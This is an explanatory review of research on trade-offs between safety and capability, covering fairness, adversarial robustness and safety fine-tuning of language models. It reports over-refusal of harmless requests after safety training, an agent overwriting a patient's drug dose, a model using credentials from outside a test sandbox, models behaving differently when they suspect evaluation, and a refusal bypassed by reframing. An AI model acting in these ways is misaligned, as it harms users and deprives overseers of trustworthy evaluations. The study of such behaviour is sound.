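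The curves also differed between datasets. Near-perfect fairness seemed much easier to achieve on the online comments than on the criminal records, so the same fairness requirement would be far stricter for the criminal records. Limits that hold for every possible classifier can be too loose to be useful. For example, on the income data, no method that Taufiq and colleagues tested reached a theoretical frontier that other researchers had derived without restricting the type of model.

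### What more data might allow

*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) estimated two limits for each task. The data-based limit is the best a classifier could do after learning from a particular dataset. The label-based limit is the best an ideal classifier could do if it knew everyone's label and group. Results between the two limits may be possible with more data, but results beyond the label-based limit are impossible. The researchers estimated both limits by training networks on different weighted sums of accuracy and fairness.

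They then tested more than 1,000 existing image models. One task was to identify people's sex from photos equally well for seven racial groups. The estimated data-based limit was 96.2% accuracy with an equal-opportunity gap of 0.26 percentage points, so there was essentially no trade-off. Three methods designed for fairness reached 91.0% to 93.4% accuracy, with gaps of 1.3 to 1.7 points. Among more than 100 models that match images to text, the more accurate ones tended to be less fair, but this probably didn't reflect a real trade-off, at least on this task.

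A few other models, trained on much larger image collections, passed the data-based limit. Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest that the extra data explains this. But their method is not guaranteed to find the best possible curve, so the estimated limit may have been too low. It may also have been too high for new photos, since they estimated it without holding back any data for testing. When a model passes an estimated frontier, it can mean either that the frontier has moved or that the estimate was wrong.

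More recent work shows that the answer also depends on what kinds of decision a company may make. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) analyses when randomising decisions improves the best available compromises. Under a standard that puts the worst-off first, randomising helps only when the decision-maker and the people affected have conflicting interests and very unequal stakes. Researchers can now partly answer whether fairness reduces accuracy for a given dataset, fairness standard and class of models, but there is still no general answer.

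### A conflict built into the data

Image classifiers can fail when someone changes every pixel so slightly that people hardly notice. A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of images it still labels correctly under the worst such change. Researchers estimate it by attacking the classifier, so a stronger attack may later show that the true figure is lower.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image models and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On a curve fitted to the models, the change to an image needed to fool a model was about two-thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%. This was only a correlation among existing models.

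In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) invented a task in which they could prove that the two conflict. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each example also has many weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an average just above zero for class +1 and just below zero for class −1.

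Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Each feature's sign matches the class only 51% of the time. But when a classifier averages all 10,000, the random variation largely cancels out, and the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 can turn +0.03 into −0.03, which makes the same classifier almost always wrong. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so this shift hardly changes it, and a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

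No classifier can combine the best of both. In 5% of ordinary cases, the strong feature points to the wrong class and the weak ones to the right class. A classifier with 99% accuracy can afford mistakes in only 1% of cases, so when the two conflict, it can side with the strong feature at most a fifth of the time. Under attack, the two conflict in 95% of cases and the strong feature is the one that is right. The classifier gets at most a fifth of these right, which is 19%. (Making its permitted mistakes elsewhere would help it even less.) In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is δ,

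robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can reach at most 76% accuracy on attacked examples. More data, more compute or cleverer methods cannot raise this limit, because the attacked examples look exactly like ordinary examples of the other class. The trade-off in this task is genuine, but whether real images resemble the task is still an open question.

In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that training against attacks sometimes raised ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, but lowered it when there were more. A researcher who tested only small datasets might have concluded that robustness and accuracy support each other.

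### How far apart real images are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that real image classes do not overlap in this way. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If classes are at least 2ε apart and an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε, a classifier can in principle label every image correctly, even after an attack.

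The proof uses a classifier that assigns each image to the class containing the nearest possible image. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2ε from any other. After the attack, it is at most ε from its own class and at least ε from any other. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, its own class is always nearer.

Yang and colleagues checked the separation in four datasets. The table gives the smallest distance they found between images of different classes.

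| Dataset | Usual ε | Separation needed (2ε) | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, ten classes) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

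Three of the 73,257 SVHN training images were very noisy or had conflicting labels, so the researchers left them out. Restricted ImageNet contained a few similar cases.

These figures show that overlap does not force a trade-off on these benchmarks. They do not show how to build the perfect classifier, which would require access to every possible image of every class. They also come from curated datasets, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real uses are messier. The figures are consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, which is about a task whose bell curves do overlap.

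Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that poor *generalisation* is why nobody had trained a good classifier, if one exists. Generalisation is a network's ability to apply what it has learned to new images. The researchers used adversarial training, which teaches a network with images altered to fool it. On its CIFAR-10 training images, the network was 99.8% accurate, and about 93% accurate under attack, so it was evidently large enough to be both accurate and robust on those images. On new images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. Ordinary training gave 93.8% on new images but 0% under attack.

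The researchers then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, it raised one robust method's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since an existing technique could improve both scores, the earlier network had been an interior model.

### What data and scale have achieved since

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a much larger CIFAR-10 network on 500 million images, most of them computer-generated. It reached 93.7% ordinary accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. It was about as accurate as Yang and colleagues' ordinary network and far more robust than any of their robust ones, even though it faced a stronger attack. Much of the conflict between accuracy and robustness among the 2020 models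 has therefore disappeared. But the new network used vastly more data and compute, so its results don't show that the older ones could have done better with the data and compute they had.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. To find out why accuracy would level off, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like something else. If people classified every other image correctly, their average accuracy would also be about 90%.

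The human test is small, but it reveals a flaw in the benchmark, which penalises a network for giving an altered image the same label people do. After removing the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose to 79.5%. The conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible goes too far. The predicted ceiling is an extrapolation for one family of networks and one way of training them, and Yang and colleagues' proof still allows for a classifier that gives every altered image its original label, though such a classifier may not be desirable.

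Later work has found smaller gains. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied 36 vision models and found that using ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, while making the model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Those attacks included random noise, masks and changes of style, which are easier to withstand than the worst possible change. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) raised the ordinary accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network from 82.1% to 82.6% and its robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.0%, compared with the previous best training method, but on 10,000 test images the 0.3-point gain in robust accuracy could be due to chance.

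A sizeable accuracy gap remains between robust and ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. For the most common type of attack, robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on the harder CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was 93.6% accurate, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5%. The newest robust models in the comparison date from 2024, and the unavoidable loss may be smaller than these figures.

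Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer an explanation for the gap in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied all the images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photos of one class varied in only about 10. Many of the network's "cats" look like noise to people, and a small change can turn almost any image into one. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had narrower categories, but even the most robust were still far from human perception. This is a correlation, so narrowing the categories might not be enough to make a network robust. If it is necessary, the remaining gap reflects how poorly networks have learned the categories, and it may close without sacrificing accuracy.

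### What is missing for language models

Tsipras and colleagues could prove a conflict because they had specified the distribution of their data. Nobody can do that for the requests people send to a chatbot, which change with the news, the product and attackers' methods. Researchers can invent tasks with known distributions, and theorists have proved some limits for language models, but how far each result applies to real use depends on how well its assumptions match it.

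Separation is even harder to establish. Changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous, while a complete rewrite may leave its meaning intact, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of distance. Sometimes there is no separation at all, as when a nurse and a poisoner ask about a lethal dose in identical words. A model that has only the text must treat them alike, so it either refuses the nurse or helps the poisoner. The conflict is real for such a model, though information about the user might resolve it. How much it matters depends on how often such requests occur, which benchmarks made of clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts cannot measure.

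Safety labels can be biased in the same way as the managers' ratings, so even a correct proof that capability and safety conflict when measured with those labels would not show that they conflict for users.

An explicit class of models is the easiest of these to supply. A researcher could choose all the versions of one open model that a stated fine-tuning method can produce within a fixed budget. Taufiq and colleagues' upper limit would then apply. Suppose a model from this class answers 500 randomly chosen capability questions and 500 randomly chosen safety prompts, each marked right or wrong. The researcher could then be 95% confident that the class contains a model whose true capability and safety scores are both no more than about 6 points below the measured ones. This guarantee would cover only prompts like those in the sample, so it might not hold against an attacker, who does not choose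 prompts at random.

Setting a limit in the other direction would again require estimating Δ. Taufiq and colleagues could check their estimate against dozens of training runs by seven other methods because those runs took little compute. The same check for language models would take far more compute and would still cover only versions of the chosen base model.

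## What training experiments on language models show

Researchers usually study the conflict between safety and capability in language models by training one or more small open models for safety and comparing their scores before and after. Safety training has halved some models' reasoning scores and left others unchanged or slightly higher. Much of the difference comes from the details of the training and from the baselines the researchers chose.

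### Four models near one line

The most consistent trade-off appears in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, by Benjamin Plaut of UC Berkeley. He trained agents on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a second language model simulates the agent's tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but dangerous to carry out carelessly. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. A third model gives each run separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

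Plaut started with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their developers had already trained them for safety, but the models still scored badly because they usually acted at the first opportunity. For example, when given the metformin request, Qwen guessed a dose and overwrote the patient's order.

To retrain the models, he collected 3,888 runs from 27 models and paired runs of the same task whose scores differed by at least two points. He then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the better run in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. He trained for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for each followed by the other, and for the average of the two. He tested the retrained models on tasks held out of training, with a different grader.

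The table averages the scores over the four models and both graders, for the setting that let training change the models more.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both at once | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| GPT-5.1, for comparison | 2.54 | 2.35 |

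Safety training raised safety by 1.04 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.73, a loss of about 0.7 points of helpfulness per point of safety gained. Training for both at once produced a smaller change in the same ratio. Across all training methods, a straight line explained 77% of the variation in how the models' scores changed.

The study's main finding is that safety training survived later helpfulness training. Plaut measured this by comparing the safety that remained after both stages with the most that the second stage could have removed:

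(2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48) ≈ 0.84

So 84% of the safety gain persisted. In the opposite order, 11% or less of the helpfulness gain survived on average.

The table suggests that this may be because the second stage, helpfulness training, was too weak to undo the first. On its own, helpfulness training left average helpfulness almost unchanged, at 2.21 compared with 2.22, and lowered it for Llama. Plaut doubts that his helpfulness training was simply ineffective but says he has not ruled it out.

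### Why the line is probably not the frontier

The training data included runs by GPT-5.1. That model beat every row of the table on both scores, except that "safety only" was 0.04 points safer. But GPT-5.1 is almost certainly much larger than the four models, so its scores do not show what a model with 14 billion parameters can do.

However, the behaviour that earns high scores is fairly simple. An agent that looks up the missing information and then acts typically gets 3 for both safety and helpfulness. One that offers the user clear options without acting gets 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. After safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B also got 3 and 2 when it responded to the metformin request by asking for the new dose, so a small model can behave this way at least some of the time.

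The design of the joint training may explain why the models did not learn to combine safety with helpfulness more often. An agent that refuses outright typically gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5, while an ideal run averages 3. Plaut kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least 2, so the joint data could not contain pairs that favoured careful work over such a refusal. Pairs that favoured careful work over recklessness were missing too, because an agent that completes the task recklessly might get 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, an average of 2. The models mostly learned to prefer decent runs to bad ones, which gave them little guidance on how to be both safe and helpful.

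The joint dataset was also smaller, with 2,093 pairs from one grader and 3,580 from the other, compared with more than 10,000 for each separate goal. An easy follow-up would be to accept pairs with a smaller difference and check whether the models still fall on the line.

These results suggest that the trade-off is only apparent and comes from the training method. Proving this would take a model of the same size, trained within the same limits, that clearly beats the line. The study covers only one benchmark and one training method. It used low-rank updates, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. A larger addition gave nearly the same result (the line explained 75% of the variation), but Plaut lacked the memory to train all the weights. Even so, the experiments took about 400 days of computing on a single chip.

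### How much reasoning does safety training cost?

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported one of the largest losses. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They tried two datasets: DirectRefusal, where every response has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, where another model's long reasoning comes before the answer.

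| Version of s1.1-32B | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but one of their other results is evidence against this. When they trained a model called LIMO32B on SafeChain, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the share of its answers that were harmful rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The original model was better on both measures, so the lost accuracy cannot have been exchanged for safety. When trained on DirectRefusal, the model may also have learned to cut its reasoning short on every question, including harmless ones.

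In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller loss of capability with the same number of examples. They started with about 41,000 harmful requests and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 work through a written safety policy before answering each one. They kept only the responses to which another model gave full marks, then cut these down to a varied set of 1,000. They trained five models on this set, all of which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

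| Model size (parameters) | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| 7 billion | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| 8 billion | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| 14 billion | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| 32 billion | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

On average, safety rose by 40 points and reasoning fell by 1.1. The largest model improved on both, so the original version was inside the frontier on these averages. Its reasoning gain was small and uneven. It solved about 12 more of 164 programming problems but two fewer of 30 competition mathematics problems.

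The same STAR-1 data can evidently lead to a small loss of reasoning ability or a large one. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 1,000 examples to train s1.1-7B, and the model's reasoning score fell from 57.8 to 40.7. That 17-point loss compares with 3 points for the model of the same size in the original study. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was five times as high as in the original. The starting model and some of the tests also differed, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap. Huang and colleagues had used the higher rate too, so some of the loss they found may have been avoidable.

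### Training on the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspected that safety training harms reasoning because the safety examples come from other models, so the model being trained has to imitate an unfamiliar style. They had s1.1-7B rewrite the examples in its own words, discarded failed rewrites, and trained the model on the rest.

| Training data | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original examples | Safety, rewritten |
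|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting R1-ACT, a dataset that teaches a fixed sequence of safety checks, doubled the reasoning score compared with training on the original data, without lowering average safety. At least 21 points of the original loss were therefore unnecessary. But the original data was a weak baseline, and the model trained on the rewritten data still scored 15 points below its starting score of 57.8.

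They also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. This suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to recognise harmful requests, so in principle a small change might be enough to make it refuse them.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained a model on its own answers instead of fixed examples. They made a frozen copy of the model and instructed the copy to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The original model answered without this instruction, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards the copy's. On harmful requests, the two models' probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens, where a model usually commits to helping or refusing. Most of the training signal therefore came from those tokens, and the rest of the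 answer changed less.

Across five models, scores averaged 4 points higher on safety and 3 points higher on reasoning with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning on answers the model had written itself. Both used the same source of prompts. This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning had left room to improve.

Only two of the five models improved on their original versions in both the combined safety score and reasoning. Qwen3-8B gained more, with its average reasoning score rising from 84.0 to 86.6, but all of that increase came from two programming tests. Its scores on the two mathematics tests and the science test fell slightly. Fine-tuning on SafeChain raised one of the programming scores by almost as much, so the improvement may have little to do with the new method. Perhaps any further training helped the model format its code as the test required.

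### Better than what?

*SAVeR²* (2026) measures the alignment tax, which it calls the safety tax, from the original model, because a method can beat every other method and still make the model worse than it was before. Using another method as the baseline can make a modest result look impressive, especially if that method damages the model badly.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for both comparisons. Its method limits safety training to changes that hardly affect ordinary tasks. Suppose part of a network multiplies two inputs by the weights 2 and 3 and adds the results. If ordinary tasks always produce the inputs (1, 0), the output is 2. Raising the second weight from 3 to 8 leaves that output at 2 but changes the output for (0, 1) from 3 to 8. If harmful requests produce (0, 1), training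 can change the model's response to them without affecting ordinary tasks.

In matrix form, if the columns of K are the inputs from ordinary tasks, W is the weights and Δ is the change, the method requires ΔK = 0. It follows that

(W + Δ)K = WK

Real tasks use almost every direction at least slightly, so Niu and colleagues sampled 1,000 ordinary tasks and treated the directions those tasks hardly used as free. The protection is therefore approximate and covers only tasks like those in the sample.

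The table averages their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over seven capability tests and seven tests of harmful answers. The last three rows are rival methods.

| Version | Capability | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.9 | 10.7% |
| Null-space method | 59.1 | 3.2% |
| BFPO | 59.1 | 8.0% |
| W-DOOR | 42.5 | 3.8% |
| SafeRLHF | 44.3 | 17.7% |

SafeRLHF is a very weak baseline because it made the model both less capable and more harmful. BFPO, a stronger baseline, matches the null-space method on capability but leaves more than twice as many harmful answers. The null-space version does at least as well as the original model on both the capability and safety averages, so on these tests the original was inside the frontier and the safety gain came with no measurable loss of capability. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, harmful answers fell from 7.7% to 3.1%, and average capability fell slightly,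 from 43.6 to 43.0.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defines the safety tax as a loss that fine-tuning for safety will "inevitably" cause. The Qwen result is a counterexample, at least for the abilities these tests measure, but it does not show that capability and safety no longer conflict. When Niu and colleagues increased their sample of ordinary tasks from 500 to 2,000, the method preserved capability better but improved safety less, because fewer directions were free. Both models had also already had safety training, so they needed less improvement than the reasoning models.

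*SafeSteer* (2026) also reports almost no loss of capability. Its method moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average capability score from 68.9 to 69.2 and cut successful attacks to 1.5%, compared with 3.8% for the best rival method. But results for baseline methods can be unreliable. W-DOOR, one of the baselines, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average from 63.6 to 37.8 in this study, and only from 43.6 to 40.8 in the one by Niu and colleagues. The averages may cover different tests, and the two teams may have tuned W-DOOR differently. Either way, a reader of only one study would misjudge how much W-DOOR typically lowers capability.

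### Which parts of the model to train

The baseline also matters in Cai and colleagues' study of attention heads. They gave each head a conflict score, which is high if the safety and capability gradients point in different directions and switching the head off harms capability more than safety. They then trained different quarters of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples.

| Heads trained | Capability | Safety |
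|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 |
| Quarter with the highest conflict | 56.0 | 91.8 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 |
| Quarter with the lowest conflict | 61.3 | 92.6 |
| All, with PCGrad | 59.7 | 89.8 |
| Quarter with the lowest conflict, with PCGrad | 64.8 | 89.7 |

Training only the quarter of heads with the lowest conflict scores gave a capability score 24.5 points higher than training all of them. But training a random quarter gave 21 of those points, so most of the gain came from training fewer heads. The random quarter also scored higher on safety, so neither choice was better on both measures. With Qwen, the low-conflict heads beat the random ones on both capability and safety, so the conflict score seems to contain some useful information.

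Training all the heads was a poor baseline because it damaged the model in a way unrelated to safety. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 87.4 to 20.8, partly because it stopped showing its working. When asked for the total number of frogs in two lakes, one with 45 frogs and the other with 20% fewer, it skipped the calculation and answered 66 instead of 81. PCGrad, the earlier method for removing conflicting parts of gradients, recovered most of the lost score even when all the heads were trained.

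The best combination for Llama lost 1.3 points of capability and gained 22 points of safety. Cai and colleagues therefore showed that most of the 29-point loss from ordinary training was avoidable. It is still unknown whether the last 1.3 points are avoidable too.

### When safety means refusing

Most of these studies measure safety by giving a model harmful requests and counting the answers that a grader considers unsafe. A model can improve its score by refusing more requests. Refusing harmless requests, which researchers call *over-refusal*, hurts users, but many capability tests miss it because their questions, such as mathematics problems, rarely look dangerous. The main comparison by Niu and colleagues has no test designed to detect it.

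Studies that look for over-refusal usually find it. *PolicyAlign* (2026) reports that earlier training methods made models much less willing to answer harmless prompts that look dangerous, and that its own method reduced the problem. After training on STAR-1, two models answered only 68.9% of such prompts. Wang, Tu and colleagues then added to the training data up to 915 harmless requests, written to resemble the harmful ones, with helpful answers. The models then answered 78.1% of the harmless prompts and reasoned slightly better, but their average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

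Better training can reduce both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, though some of the conflict between avoiding one and avoiding the other may be genuine, since a few requests are truly ambiguous. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model that Fu and colleagues trained, gave harmful answers to 15% of harmful prompts and refused 6% of harmless ones when trained with their method. With ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers, the rates were 19% and 15%, so ordinary fine-tuning had not reached the frontier.

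A score that combines harmful answers and over-refusals can hide a large increase in one of them. Fu and colleagues average three tests of harmful answers with two tests of over-refusal. Qwen3-8B's average safety score rose from 83.3 to 96.4. Its harmful answers fell from 27.3% to 1.9%, but its refusals on WildBenign, a set of harmless requests, rose from 0.5% to 11.3%. Refusals on WildBenign rose for all five models. If over-refusal is scored separately, none of the five trained models dominates its original.

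How much this matters depends on how many requests are harmful. If 1 in 1,000 is, and real requests resemble those in the tests, then out of 100,000 requests the training would prevent about 25 harmful answers and cause about 10,800 needless refusals, or more than 400 for each harmful answer prevented. That tradeoff, which the combined score doesn't show, might be worthwhile if the harmful answers could help someone build a weapon, but probably not if most of them are merely rude.

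Refusal is an even poorer measure of safety for agents. One ToolEmu task asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building, and Plaut points out that refusing could be one of the least safe responses.

Average attack success rates can also make a model look safer than it is. When attackers tried many human-written prompts on the trained Qwen3-8B, only 0.7% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded for 61.6% of the 159 harmful tasks. The second figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying. It was 100% before training and 90.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

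### Successive releases

The models in these experiments are small, and most are well behind the best current ones. Companies rarely publish comparable experiments on their strongest models, but successive releases offer some evidence, because a newer model may improve on the one it replaces in capability or safety without getting worse on the other.

In a recent case, testers put Anthropic's Claude Mythos models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that was easier than usual to escape. Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the later Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. As the title indicates, the newer model was also better at finding software bugs, so it outperformed the older one on both measures.

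This result is better evidence about the frontier than a gain over a weak baseline, because Mythos 5 was a leading company's flagship model. But the comparison is uncontrolled, since Mythos 5.2 may have had more compute, better data or new methods. It also covers only one kind of safety, staying inside a sandbox.

### Tests that a model can recognise

More seriously, Mythos 5.2 may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

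A short calculation shows how much uncertainty this could create. Let a be the share of test scenarios in which the model suspects a test, r the rate at which it leaves the sandbox in those scenarios, and q the rate in the others. Then

measured rate = a × r + (1 − a) × q

If suspicion makes no difference, r and q are both 3.1%, and the test is a good guide to real use. If the model instead never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test, then with a = 0.96, a measured rate of 3.1% would mean q = 0.031 / 0.04, or about 78%.

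The extreme case is unlikely, because the 96% comes from a different test and a model that considers whether it is being tested may behave as it would have anyway. But the measured rate alone doesn't show whether the fall from 39% to 3.1% reflects a safer model, a more suspicious one, or some of each.

The problem affects more than one company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warns that testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. Both scores are then in doubt, since a model might appear safer or less capable than it is.

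To check for this, developers can compare scenarios in which the model voiced suspicion with similar ones in which it did not, although a model may suspect a test without saying so. They can make the same scenario more or less realistic and see whether behaviour changes. They can also compare test results with records of real use. If Mythos 5.2 tries to get around restrictions about as rarely when customers use it as it did in the sandbox, the improvement is probably real.

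## Theoretical limits on combining safety and capability

A proof can show that some combinations of safety and capability are impossible for every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has trained. Suppose the most capable tested model with a safety score of at least 90 has a capability score of 70, and a proof shows that no model that safe can exceed 85. The highest achievable capability at that safety level, c*(90), is then between 70, which training runs can establish, and 85, which requires the proof. The tested model is therefore at most 15 points short of the frontier.

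An *outer bound* is a limit that no achievable model can pass. Tsipras and colleagues could prove one for their robustness example because they had specified the data themselves. Theorists who study language models have to make more doubtful assumptions, and some of their results are not outer bounds.

### Why a conflict might be real

Some conflicts between safety and capability come from how the two are defined. If safety is the share of requests a model refuses and capability is the share it carries out, the two add up to 100% for every model. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, which objects to using refusal counts to measure safety, divides safe behaviour into competence (doing the task), restraint (staying within the authority the user granted) and resistance (rejecting an attacker's instructions). It points out that a refuse-or-comply test combines competence and resistance into a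 single yes or no and leaves out restraint. Scoring all three separately removes the conflict created by the definitions, though another may remain.

Limited capacity can also cause a conflict, as it did in the networks whose shared layer was too narrow. This kind of trade-off is real only when the model's size is limited.

Caution can slow an agent down. If a task takes four minutes and a safety check takes one minute, checking every task cuts the agent's output from 15 tasks an hour to 12. If the agent can tell which tenth of its tasks are risky and checks only those, it completes 14.6 an hour. Caution can also limit what an agent learns, because an agent that never tries an unfamiliar action may not find out whether it works.

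Anwar and colleagues give an example from control engineering, where guaranteeing good behaviour under the worst disturbance lowers average performance. Suppose one setting of a machine produces an error of 1 on ordinary days and 10 on the 5% of days with a fault, while another always produces an error of 3. The first has a lower average error (1.45) but a higher worst-case error. The operator has to choose between them unless a sensor detects the fault in time to switch.

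The hardest conflicts to remove may be those in which the same knowledge serves good and harmful purposes.

### Knowledge that helps and harms

Knowledge of this kind is called *dual-use*. Virology, for example, helps people develop vaccines but could also help them create a biological threat.

Suppose 3% of legitimate requests are worded identically to 30% of harmful ones, and a model sees only the text. If it answers a fraction *a* of these ambiguous requests, it can help at most (97 + 3*a*)% of legitimate users and turn away at most (100 − 30*a*)% of harmful ones. Answering all of them puts these limits at 100% and 70% respectively, and refusing all of them puts them at 97% and 100%. The percentages are invented, but no training method could exceed the limits they imply, because a model must treat a nurse and a poisoner alike if they send the same text.

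Information about the user could separate the two groups. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that whether a model should refuse such a request depends on who made it and why. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that the user's skill matters too, since someone who asks how to make a toxic molecule also needs the expertise to make it. The harm an answer does therefore depends on the user as well as the model, and a limit on models that see only text does not apply to a service that verifies its customers.

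Some developers try to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, a technique called unlearning. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that dangerous capabilities can emerge from combinations of harmless ones, so there may be no specific piece of knowledge to delete. Deletion can also weaken a model's safeguards, which may depend on the same knowledge.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps hazardous knowledge in the model but marks it during training, and trains the model to predict the responses it should refuse. This method combined safety and usefulness better than the unlearning and refusal methods it was compared with, so part of the conflict between the two goals under those methods was avoidable.

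Current models also seem well short of any limit that dual use imposes. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same tasks, using a helpfulness score that depends on the response being safe. Models averaged only 0.48 on the ambiguous versions. But when they responded safely to both the harmless and the ambiguous version of a task, the ambiguity lowered the score by only 0.04. Most of the loss came from unsafe responses rather than overcautious ones. The tasks on which models stayed safe may have been easier, so 0.04 could understate how much caution would lower scores on the rest.

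### When an attacker can read the same advice

A model that can't tell well-meaning users from malicious ones might still be able to give an answer that helps only the well-meaning ones. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such an answer always exists in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. In their opening example, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user upset a coworker, but when the user claimed to be the target and asked what tactics to expect, it listed them.

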